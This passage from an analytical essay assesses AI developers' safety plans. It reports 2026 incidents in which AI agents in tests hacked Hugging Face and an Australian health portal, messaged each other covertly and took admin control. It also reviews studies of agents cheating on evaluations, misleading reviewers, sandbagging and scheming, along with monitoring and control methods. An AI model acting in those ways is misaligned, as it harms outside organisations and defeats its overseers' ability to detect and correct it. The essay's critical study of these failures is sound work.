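In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent evaluators, whose work will include checking some of these instruments. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that six people from Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months. One claim they will test is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt by a model to subvert its safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and that Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. The evaluators' findings should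 be more informative than another set of good scores, because they concern whether a bad result could be detected.

### How long developers took to notice in 2026

Several AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026, and the dates give a rough measure of *D*, the time people need to notice and understand a warning sign.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told others |
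|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | The Australian government on 10 September |
| Breaches during tests (Anthropic) | From April | By 30 July | The public on 30 July |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to link it to its own agents, and Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, but staff didn't connect it to Hugging Face until the two companies compared findings on 20 July. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that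 by the time OpenAI noticed, the attacker was no longer a threat to Hugging Face and the FBI already knew about the attack.

Nine days would be a respectable time for tracing an attack that came without warning. This one had plenty of warning:

- On 12 May, an agent in training left a message for other agents, although OpenAI had not given them a way to communicate.
- By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet without permission. Around that time, an internal team observed both the messages and the internet access.
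- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to agents taking a cybersecurity test and found that they were exchanging messages. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They took it offline and repaired it.
- On 7 July, the cybersecurity tests resumed. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

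Different people at OpenAI therefore saw parts of the same problem at least three times before the attack. Responders had already identified the agents' message board in June, yet OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about it or understand why the agents' communication mattered. If we count from 26 May, OpenAI had 46 days of warning before the attack began and took 55 days to understand what its agents were doing.

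Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In May, the team saw something, but its meaning didn't reach the right people, which is a failure of the third condition. In June, the staff on duty understood a good deal and decided to carry on, which is closer to a failure of the fourth. The June case is also the situation Yudkowsky described. The alert was real, but no rule required staff to stop the test after such an alert, so someone had to decide whether it was serious enough.

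OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Outsiders have scrutinised its account of those weeks less than its account of the attack. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, wrote a 91-page analysis of the incident, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events from 7 to 13 July.

The Medicare case went unnoticed for much longer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament. An internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending gained access to non-public files on a government statistics portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had documented this by 12 August, almost eight weeks later, after a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency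 responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, about four weeks after that.

The agency was also slow to notice OpenAI's email, which was sent to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public and went unnoticed for almost a day and a half. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident on 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected the breach themselves, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

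The agent got into the portal about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had discovered this breach within a week, it would have known by late June that its agents were breaking into other organisations' systems, and it would have had about two weeks to act before the attack. Instead, it discovered the breach only after the attack prompted it to investigate. In the illustration where the horizon doubles every month, the 12 weeks between the breach and the email would have exceeded the two-month warning by about three weeks.

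In another case, outsiders also saw signs before OpenAI said anything. In September, Fortune (2026) described a report by outside researchers on AI agents that had been exchanging messages on a German wiki. The wiki's moderators were already deleting the pages in June, and the agents tried to carry on. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or entities with links to OpenAI, which the researchers took as evidence that staff had found out and intervened. This inference is reasonable, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. If the researchers are right, people at OpenAI could recognise this kind of behaviour and stop it.

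Anthropic disclosed its breaches on 30 July, three to four months after the first one. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both revealed such incidents in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, so the problem was evidently not limited to OpenAI. One public incident probably also prompted other developers to search their own records, so a warning sign at one company can help all of them if that company publishes it quickly.

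OpenAI has tried to shorten the delay. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that it introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally. An Australian government employee's email, included in the tabled documents, cited news reports that OpenAI would disclose incidents publicly within six business days once they were ready, or within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. OpenAI had waited about 20 business days to tell Australia. The new deadlines would help with that part of the delay, but not with the eight weeks in which OpenAI had no record of the breach.

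### Missed signs or successful warnings

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", and there is a good case for that description. The agents damaged another company's security, but the harm was nowhere near as severe as what the agendas are meant to prevent. The incident gave developers evidence that no theoretical argument could have, and they responded with tighter controls and pauses in training. On this reading, the premise held, because the warning came well before any catastrophe.

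OpenAI can also point out that it had switched off many safeguards for these tests to measure what its models could do. In follow-up tests, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. When OpenAI later ran its production review system on a set of the agents' runs, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. So OpenAI had at least one tool that could have caught the attack, but it was not using that tool during the tests.

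The main model behind the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, which also supports a less comforting reading. Iterative deployment is supposed to reveal problems through public use, so it could not have produced a warning about a model the public never used. OpenAI's 2025 statement also recommends studying risky behaviour in secure test environments, but in this case the danger came from the test environment. A developer that relies on early warning signs therefore has to watch its training runs and internal tests at least as closely as its products.

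OpenAI's vigilance also had little to do with limiting the damage. The agents were looking for ways to pass a test, and most already had the answer they needed, but agents with a more destructive aim would have had the same nine days to act. Hugging Face dealt with the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

We should also be careful about taking reassurance from the order of events. AI has not yet caused severe harm of the kind these plans describe, so every warning sign so far has come before it. That would be true even if the eventual catastrophe came without any sign. The incidents of 2026 can show that developers are slow to notice warning signs, but not that there will always be one.

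Developers already seem to have plenty of warning signs. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations in a lawsuit, and the incidents probably vary a lot in seriousness. But if the number is roughly right, a developer has to pick out the few that matter from a steady stream of odd behaviour. The staff who let the test continue in June may have found that hard because they had become used to frequent warnings.

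For agents that attack computer systems, the first condition held in 2026, the second held when developers used the monitors they had, and the third failed repeatedly. Expecting the same of the risks Google DeepMind has deferred would be unwise. The agents that attacked Hugging Face crashed a server, wrote their plans in plain language and broke into a company that was watching for intruders. A model whose goals had slowly changed might do none of these things for a long time.

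## Testing the premise that AI will help enough with safety research

If AI research speeds up, developers will have less time to notice a warning sign and design a safeguard. All three agendas expect AI to make up for some of that lost time by doing part of the safety research. This premise combines three claims:

- AI can do the research that safety requires.
- People can tell whether it has done that research well.
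- AI speeds up safety research at least as much as it speeds up capabilities research.

The plans need AI to help produce good safety research, people to be able to tell it from bad research, and the results to arrive in time to be useful.

### How far each developer relies on AI help

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. Its main goal was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person. OpenAI planned to run this system on a large scale and use it to align superintelligence. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team before it had built such a system. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI still counts on greater intelligence to help align superintelligence.

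Shah and colleagues contrast their plan with OpenAI's because they see automation as a way to speed up alignment research, not as the main aim, though they agree that developers should automate the research when they can. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because they also expect that automated researchers may have made human ones obsolete before anyone builds superintelligence. Google DeepMind's plan moves towards automation as progress accelerates, so the company could end up relying on it as heavily as OpenAI once intended to.

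Anthropic's 2023 agenda makes no such commitment. The clearest statement from inside the company is "The Checklist", a 2024 blog post by Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman. Filan describes the post as built around automating safety work, with today's researchers mainly working out how to hand their research over to AI. Filan doesn't think the post is Anthropic's official plan, and it would be unfair to hold the company to it.

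These differences matter if AI turns out to be a poor safety researcher. OpenAI's 2023 plan would have lost its central component. Google DeepMind would still have its human researchers and their methods, which might be enough if AI progress were slow.

### Why bootstrapping needs an aligned system

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from AISI, describes how bootstrapping might work. People first confirm that an AI system is not scheming, which means pursuing a hidden objective. Many copies of that system then help human researchers align a more capable successor and gather evidence about whether the successor is scheming. If the evidence is good enough, the developer deploys the successor, which joins the research on the next system, and AI does more of the work each time.

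Developers hope that each system will be only a little more capable than the last, so that its predecessor can align it. Bootstrapping therefore depends on the premise of continuity. It also requires many correct judgments in a row. If a developer has a 95% chance of judging each new system correctly, and the judgments are independent, the chance of getting ten in a row right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In practice, one mistake could make the next more likely, because a scheming system that was wrongly judged safe would help produce the evidence about its successor.

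Containing a misaligned model is no substitute for aligning it, because a contained model may still sabotage safety research or put little effort into it. A monitor can look for attempts to copy the model's weights, because the developer knows what those look like, but it is much harder to spot when a model designs a slightly misleading experiment or withholds a good idea.

Shah and colleagues say that defending against such sabotage would be harder, but not impossible. People can use some work from a system they don't trust, but only when they have a reliable test of the result. For example, if they can reliably measure honesty, they can check whether a proposed training method makes another model more honest without having to trust the system that proposed it.

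### Whether AI can do the research

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to correct ten known faults in small language models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor and sent the trained model to a separate evaluator. It could then see the scores for its own and the other agents' methods before trying again.

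The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. If the untrained model scores *b* on a test, the trained model scores *s* and a perfect score is 1, the method closes a fraction of the gap equal to

(*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

For example, a rise from 40% to 70% closes half the gap. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of scores on three to five tests for each fault, so that agents couldn't succeed by mastering only one. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third scored zero, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 53%. They also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

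For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate audit using simulated conversations to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every fault.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, for ideas on seven of the faults. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not fair. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and because the scores are noisy, the best of so many will be partly luck.

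The agents also cost much less than the human researchers, at about $4 an hour compared with $150. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, not counting the graphics processors, while a human who used all eight hours would cost $1,200. A developer could therefore afford to try many more of the agents' ideas, even if the best human ideas were better than the agents' typical ones.

People still contributed a lot to this success by choosing the tests. When the agents worked on only one test, their improvements did not generalise. The agents also relied on earlier human research. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one approach that built on published work. But they didn't seem to need day-to-day guidance, since 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that did not.

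A smaller trial came closer to bootstrapping. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 correct all ten faults at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%. The released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet's best solution used only about 2,400 training examples.

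That is a good result for so little data, but it falls well short of showing that bootstrapping works. The two models were only two points apart on Epoch AI's index, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate. The early version had already received some alignment training. In this trial, Sonnet was also trying to raise the score on the same kind of audit used to measure its success, so the score may exaggerate the general improvement in the model's behaviour.

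Opus 4.8 did much worse at research when it had no score to raise. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave it the questions behind two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how a model that makes predictions from tables of data could detect that the data had changed. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running Opus, and access to graphics processors for experiments. The human researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers on a six-point scale. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

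The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed experts beforehand, and nine of the 11 who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents lacked judgment. One planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods but stopped after five hours, having properly tried only one method. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours because of experiments too small to justify that decision, and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the design of their research, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing direction.

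Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. However, repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures. Developers have released more capable models since then, so the weakness may now be less severe.

The two studies used the same model, so the difference in their results probably has more to do with the task than with the model's general ability. AI can already do useful safety research when people have defined the problem and built a test for it. Google DeepMind's deferred risks are harder. Goal drift, for instance, has no established test, so an agent that improves models by raising their scores couldn't work on it until somebody built one.

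### Whether people can check the research

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated safety research could produce a convincing but wrong assessment even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone, because some research tasks have no clear standard of success and human judgment about them is systematically flawed. People can check a mathematical proof or code fairly well, but it is much harder to decide whether honesty tests show that a model will be honest when it has the power to do serious harm, because nobody can safely test the model in that situation.

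People make mistakes about such questions too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after decisive experiments and a new theory. Science usually recovers from such errors because later work exposes them. But in alignment, an error might be discovered only after the developer has deployed a dangerous system.

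It is fair to reply that human safety research carries the same danger. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but give several reasons to expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch:

- Developers train AI on human approval, so the errors that remain will tend to be those that human reviewers miss.
- AI can make mistakes that reviewers don't expect. An agent might give a file a name that tells the model it is testing what the test is for.
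- Copies of one model share weights and training, so they may all make the same mistake.
- AI can produce more research than people have time to read carefully.
- Some solutions for superintelligence may rest on arguments that no human can follow.

Shared mistakes are a particular problem when a developer combines many results. Suppose a developer initially thinks a new system has a 50% chance of scheming. Ten papers then each report a result that is twice as likely if the system is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, so the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, which would make the odds only 2 to 1 and the chance of scheming 33%. A developer who treated them as independent would then be far too confident, even if every paper were honest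 and careful.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth made a related argument in 2025. He thought the most likely failure was plausible work with flaws that nobody notices, and that research on containing a scheming system would do little to prevent it.

Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. His 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* partly inspired the process that Bowkis and colleagues describe. He suggests starting with experimental research, which people can check more easily, and using it to learn how far they can trust AI with conceptual work. I think this is the most promising reply, and the results of Chen and colleagues support its first half. But even experiments involve judgments that are hard to check. For example, an agent searching a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviour to look for and what counts as finding it.

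The evidence on whether AI systems do research honestly is mixed. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of attempts. In their experiment, Chen and colleagues found cheating in only 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Two-thirds of the cheating was resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. In eight cases, the agent tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve its plan. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from a cheating attempt.

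Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind. Their agents started with attractive claims but dropped them when the experiments went against them, as an honest researcher should.

These low rates count only the cheating that someone caught, and Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that automated researchers can subtly "sandbag", or underperform on purpose. This doesn't show that current models sabotage safety research of their own accord, but it means a developer can't infer from disappointing results that the model has done its best.

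Google DeepMind hopes AI can also help with the checking, through amplified oversight. Shah and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who would need a very long time to verify a contract of several thousand pages, but could quickly judge a few lines that a second AI system had flagged as mistaken. There is some evidence that this works. In one study, people who saw AI-written criticism of computer code found more bugs than people who worked alone.

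The results for debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge, are less consistent. Shah and colleagues review experiments on debate, many of which used reading-comprehension tasks where the judge could see only parts of the text. In two early studies with human debaters, debate did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. A later study found that debate helped when the debaters were strong humans but not when they were GPT-4. Another found that when an AI judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not significantly outperform asking the judge directly.

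Those experiments used models that are now old, and newer ones may be better debaters. But debate also has a theoretical weakness. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many smaller ones, only one of which is wrong, without either debater knowing which. The honest debater then can't show the judge where the mistake is. Bowkis and colleagues see a further problem for safety assessments, which have to combine many uncertain results that may share the same flaw. Existing oversight methods have no good way to do this.

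The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues show how hard it is to know whether a checker works. The agent's own reviewer rejected every draft and identified many of the flaws that the human experts later criticised. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. One of the outside reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts.

Developers could measure this directly. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one group use AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another group, also with AI help, tries to find them. If the second group missed many of the errors, the developer would know not to rely yet on research it had checked this way.

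### Whether safety research keeps pace

Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up safety and capabilities research at similar rates for now, because the two involve many of the same tasks. Small differences in how much of the work AI can do could still have large effects. If AI does a share *p* of the work *k* times faster and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

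1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*k*)

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the overall speedup when only part of a task gets faster. Suppose AI makes 70% of safety research ten times faster. A project that used to take 100 days then takes 30 days of human work and seven days of AI work, or 37 days, which is 2.7 times faster. If AI makes 90% of capabilities research ten times faster, a 100-day capabilities project takes 19 days, which is 5.3 times faster.

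| Share of the work that AI does | Overall speed-up if AI is ten times faster | Limit if AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |

These shares are made up, but they show how safety research could fall behind while making faster progress than ever. Better AI alone would not fix this. Even if AI did its share of the work instantly, safety research would be only 3.3 times faster, while capabilities research would be ten times faster.

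The share will probably be lower for safety. Capabilities researchers can usually train a model, measure its performance and try again. Safety researchers often can't measure what they care about, so they need more of the human judgment described above. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability for this reason. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour to train, but some harder faults may appear only after an AI agent has worked for several days. If a fault took three days to appear, a research agent with 48 hours could not finish a single test.

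But capabilities research also needs judgment, and the agents that lacked it in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were working on general AI research questions. If frontier developers make progress mostly by raising scores they already know how to measure, AI could soon do most of that work. If they need new ideas and have to recognise dead ends, capabilities research will be held back in much the same way as safety research. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know which is closer to the truth, and outsiders have little evidence for judging.

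Developers' reports so far fit the view that the two kinds of research share many tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Sonnet's work on Opus 4.8 involved the same stage of training but was aimed at alignment. Neither example is strong evidence of how fast the research as a whole is moving. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page safety report on Sol does not mention Sol's contribution to the smaller model.

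A developer could compensate for a slower safety field by assigning more people to it. In the example above, it would need 2.5 times as many people on the human part of safety research to match the speed of capabilities research, assuming the work divides perfectly. That would cut the human part from 30 days to 12, and with the seven days of AI work the project would take 19 days. In practice, research rarely divides that well, and experienced safety researchers are hard to find.

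Careful checking widens the gap. If people need ten extra days to check the AI's share of the safety project, the project takes 47 days instead of 37, and the speed-up falls from 2.7 to 2.1. The developer could save those days by having AI check the work too, but would then have to trust the AI checker on the questions where people find it hardest to tell whether AI is right.

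## Checking what each agenda says it will do if a premise fails

The evidence on all four premises is mixed enough that a developer should know what it would do if any of them failed. Google DeepMind's researchers considered this while writing their agenda. Albanie told Filan that working through the assumptions led him to ask "Under which circumstances do we need to throw some of this stuff away".

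A passage that answers this question is a contingency clause, and some clauses are much more useful than others. A couple planning an outdoor wedding might say that they will rethink the venue if the weather turns bad. Or they might agree that if Thursday's forecast gives more than a 40% chance of rain, the bride's sister will book the village hall that evening. Only the second version tells anyone what to do, because it settles four points:

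1. The premise: the day will be dry.
2. The evidence against it: a forecast above 40%.
3. The change: the hall replaces the garden.
4. The decision: the sister makes it, on Thursday evening.

The table grades the clauses in the developers' main agendas on these points, in the same order. "Partly" means the developer gives a general description where a reader needs a measurement or a definite step.

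| Premise | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current paradigm continues | Yes, partly, partly, no | Partly, no, no, no | Yes, no, no, no |
| General capability makes no large jumps relative to inputs | Yes, partly, partly, no | Yes, no, partly, no | Yes, no, no, no |
| Signs of danger appear early enough to act on | Yes, partly, no, no | No, no, partly, no | Yes, no, partly, no |
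| AI helps enough for safety research to keep pace | Yes, partly, partly, no | Yes, partly, no, no | Partly, partly, partly, no |

The developers mostly name the premises, but they never fully specify what would show one to be false or what they would do next. Another reader might move some of the "partly" grades up or down a step, but the fourth point, who would decide that a premise had failed, is missing from every clause.

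### Google DeepMind's clauses

Shah and colleagues consider two ways the paradigm premise could fail. If progress stalls before AI can cause severe harm, the approach fails "relatively gracefully". If it stalls later, dangerous models would already exist, but they would be the kind the plan was designed for, and the company would have more time to work on them.

Shah and colleagues write that if a new paradigm takes over, many of the plans will no longer be appropriate and the company will have to "fundamentally reconsider" its approach. This describes the problem honestly, but nobody could act on it. They do not say which of their safety measures would survive a new paradigm, or what the company would do with its existing models while it worked out a new plan.

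Both clauses are also vague about what evidence would trigger them. A wall means progress slows to "an indefinite crawl", but nobody can tell in the first few months whether a slowdown is indefinite. People who announced a wall in late 2024 were wrong. A usable clause would state how long progress must stall and on which measure.

The paper is more specific about continuity. Shah and colleagues set three limits on the jumps that the plan can tolerate, and come close to giving a number for one of them. If progress is less predictable, they would widen the safety margins. Suppose a company wants a safeguard in place before a model can do half of a set of dangerous tasks. If its forecasts can be wrong by 20 percentage points, it has to prepare as soon as it forecasts a score of 30%. If they can be wrong by 40 points, it has to prepare at 10%. With a possible error of 50 points, it would need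 the safeguard for every new model, even one forecast to score zero.

Wider margins eventually become impractical in this way, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, but their passage on continuity gives no fallback for that point, when the company would need one most. If the company can't practically provide adequate protection against what its next model might do, the obvious remaining option is not to build that model, which the passage doesn't mention.

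Of the four premises, the one about early warning has the weakest provision for failure. The paper makes deferral conditional on safety research speeding up. For goal drift, it names one thing to watch, AI's progress at meta-learning, but sets no level that would end the deferral. If a warning arrives, the company can start work on the risk, but the paper does not say what the company would do about a risk it discovered only when something went wrong. Monitoring and limits on access might still reduce the harm, but Shah and colleagues designed those measures for misaligned models in general and do not present them as a fallback for missed warnings.

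If AI speeds up capabilities research much more than safety research, Shah and colleagues think the company "may need greater investment" in applying AI to safety. They defer the details because those depend on what future AI systems are good at.

That reason is fair, but whether the investment would work depends on how the company spends it. In the earlier illustration, AI did 70% of safety research ten times faster than people, which made the whole project 2.7 times faster. Paying for AI that was 20 times faster than people would raise the overall speed-up only to 3.0, while finding a way for AI to do 80% of the work at the original speed would raise it to 3.6. So the investment should go mainly into handing over more kinds of work. That may be impossible if the remaining work needs judgment that AI lacks, in which case the remedy would fail for the same reason as the premise.

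Albanie gave a firmer answer in the interview. He described a company that keeps checking that its tests and safeguards will be ready for the next stage of progress. He said progress would have to stop if the company could not become confident enough of this. He thought it "highly plausible" that the lack of a strong safety case would hold back progress, given how hard bootstrapping is.

This is better than anything in the paper's clauses because it names a condition and a definite response. If it were company policy, it would raise the grade for the change from "partly" to "yes" in the last row of the table, and arguably in the other rows too, since a company could stop no matter which premise had failed. But Albanie said it on a podcast shortly after the paper came out, as one of many co-authors. He also called stopping a consequence of the plan rather than one of its foundations, and he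 did not say who would order it.

It is also unclear how much stopping would achieve. Shah and colleagues warn that if one incautious developer races ahead, restraint by the others "may not accomplish very much". The fallback therefore works fully only if other companies cooperate, and the paper leaves the problem of getting them to do so to governance, which is outside its scope.

### OpenAI's clauses

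OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that its progress "could hit a wall", and in 2025 that lessons from earlier models may not hold for future training paradigms. So the company had considered that the current way of building AI might stall or be replaced, but it attached no planned response to either remark.

OpenAI only implies what it would do if AI progress turned out not to be continuous. In its 2025 statement, it links its old belief in a sudden AGI moment to "outsized caution" towards present systems. This suggests that the company would return to that caution if it stopped expecting continuous progress.

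Outsized caution helps in a discontinuous world only if the developer adopts it before the leap, because once a model has turned out to be far more capable than anyone expected, it is too late to practise with weaker ones. OpenAI would therefore have to change its approach on early evidence that a leap was coming, but it does not say what evidence it would accept.

OpenAI's later *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) again describes two possible worlds. In one, AI behaves like a normal technology, society has time to adapt and ordinary policy tools work. In the other, superintelligence develops and spreads at unprecedented speed, and OpenAI would probably work closely with the agencies of several governments, especially on bioterrorism and self-improving AI. This comes closer to a contingency plan, but the second world isn't simply the failure of OpenAI's premise, because the two worlds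 differ in speed and very fast progress could still be continuous relative to inputs. OpenAI also gives no test for telling which world it is in.

OpenAI never states its premise about early warning, but two passages describe changes it might make if releasing models became too dangerous. In 2023 it wrote that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, and that it would then "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". It did not say how large the shift would have to be or what the new plans would be. The 2025 statement lists options for a model with unacceptable risks, including restricting who can use it, or keeping it private and releasing only the tools or technologies the model had developed.

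That last option is a good one, since the public could benefit from a new drug without access to the system that designed it. But all of these options respond to a danger OpenAI has already recognised, so if the warning never came, the company would have no reason to use any of them.

OpenAI admits that its belief about AI help is unproven and expects to gather evidence that "could cause us to update our approach", but it doesn't say what the new approach would be. The 2023 post gives some idea of what that evidence might be. OpenAI wanted tests that would show when its alignment techniques were failing, and it thought the ratio of safety progress to capability progress had to increase. A falling ratio would be a good warning sign, but no one knows how to measure it.

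In 2023, OpenAI called for public standards on when a developer should end a training run or withdraw a model from use, and suggested that the leading companies might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase computation. These were proposals for what the world should set up, and they did not commit OpenAI to anything in the meantime.

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* does set one firm condition, which is that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them". This would apply if safety research fell behind for any reason. But it restricts only deployment, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to deploy.

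OpenAI is much more precise about individual models than about its premises. It wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under the framework, when OpenAI judges a model's risks acceptable, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons "may no longer hold". It also considers every six months whether to update the safety reports for its most capable models.

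The framework also specifies who can change it. Seven named officers or groups, including the Safety Advisory Group and the Head of Preparedness, can propose an update. OpenAI's lawyers oversee the process, and two boards or board committees see any material change. The company reviews the whole framework at least once a year.

OpenAI could write a good contingency clause using a method it already has. It records the conditions under which it would stop judging a model safe, and it could do the same for its belief in continuous progress. It might need to check those conditions more than once a year, because a time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold between annual reviews.

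### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic organised its 2023 agenda around what it would do in different futures, which none of the other agendas does. Anthropic describes three scenarios and its role in each:

- **Optimistic.** Existing techniques, such as training models on human feedback, are already largely enough to align advanced AI. Anthropic's safety work would then mostly speed up useful applications and reduce everyday harms. The company might move some of its effort to helping policymakers with structural risks.
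- **Intermediate.** Catastrophe is possible, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. Anthropic would identify the risks, find safe ways to train powerful systems and spread those methods to others. In the easier cases it could keep improving its current techniques. In the harder ones its best hope would be mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a neural network.
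- **Pessimistic.** Nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people. Anthropic would gather evidence of this and raise the alarm, so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building such systems. In a slightly less hopeless case, it might instead urge the world to halt AI progress while researchers concentrated on safety.

Planning for several scenarios is better than relying on a single forecast, and Anthropic says how it might find out which scenario it is in. If its safety techniques keep failing, that is an important sign that the problem can't be solved. If a model passes even very hard tests, the future might be very good or very bad, because a deceptive model could also pass them. Anthropic thought telling these two cases apart would be "merely very difficult" with interpretability and nearly impossible without it.

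But the three scenarios differ in how hard alignment is, while the four premises concern how AI develops, and a large jump in capability could happen in any of the scenarios. Anthropic therefore needs to know how much time it has, as well as how hard alignment is, to decide what to do. Suppose alignment is moderately hard and would take researchers five years to solve. Anthropic's plan is then to do the work, but if a jump in capability leaves only one year, the sensible response looks much more like the pessimistic branch, with an alarm and a halt, even though the problem is solvable.

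This explains the two rows where Anthropic names a premise without a plan for its failure. It admits that its expectation of continued rapid progress "may be completely wrongheaded", but doesn't say what it would do if progress stopped or came from an unfamiliar method. It also warns that models can change suddenly as they get larger. To prepare, it planned to train small, harmless models to be deceptive and study how such tendencies vary with scale. That research might make a sudden change less surprising, but it isn't a plan for responding to one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still lists the possibility of sudden changes in capabilities with scale as a limitation of its argument about misalignment.

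Anthropic plans better for a failure of early warning, because its resolution to act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario is the only clause in the three agendas that would still apply if no warning came. But Anthropic never says what acting this way would forbid. A company that took the resolution literally might refuse to train a more capable model at all, while another might run a few extra tests and then continue.

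The pessimistic scenario also partly covers the possibility that AI assistance fails. Anthropic expected that people could not supervise advanced AI without AI assistance, so if that assistance never became good enough, Anthropic's techniques would fail and it would raise the alarm. The scenario gets only partial grades because Anthropic describes it as a discovery about alignment in general. Raising an alarm also leaves the decision to other people, who may not act on it.

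### How Anthropic changed its pledge to pause

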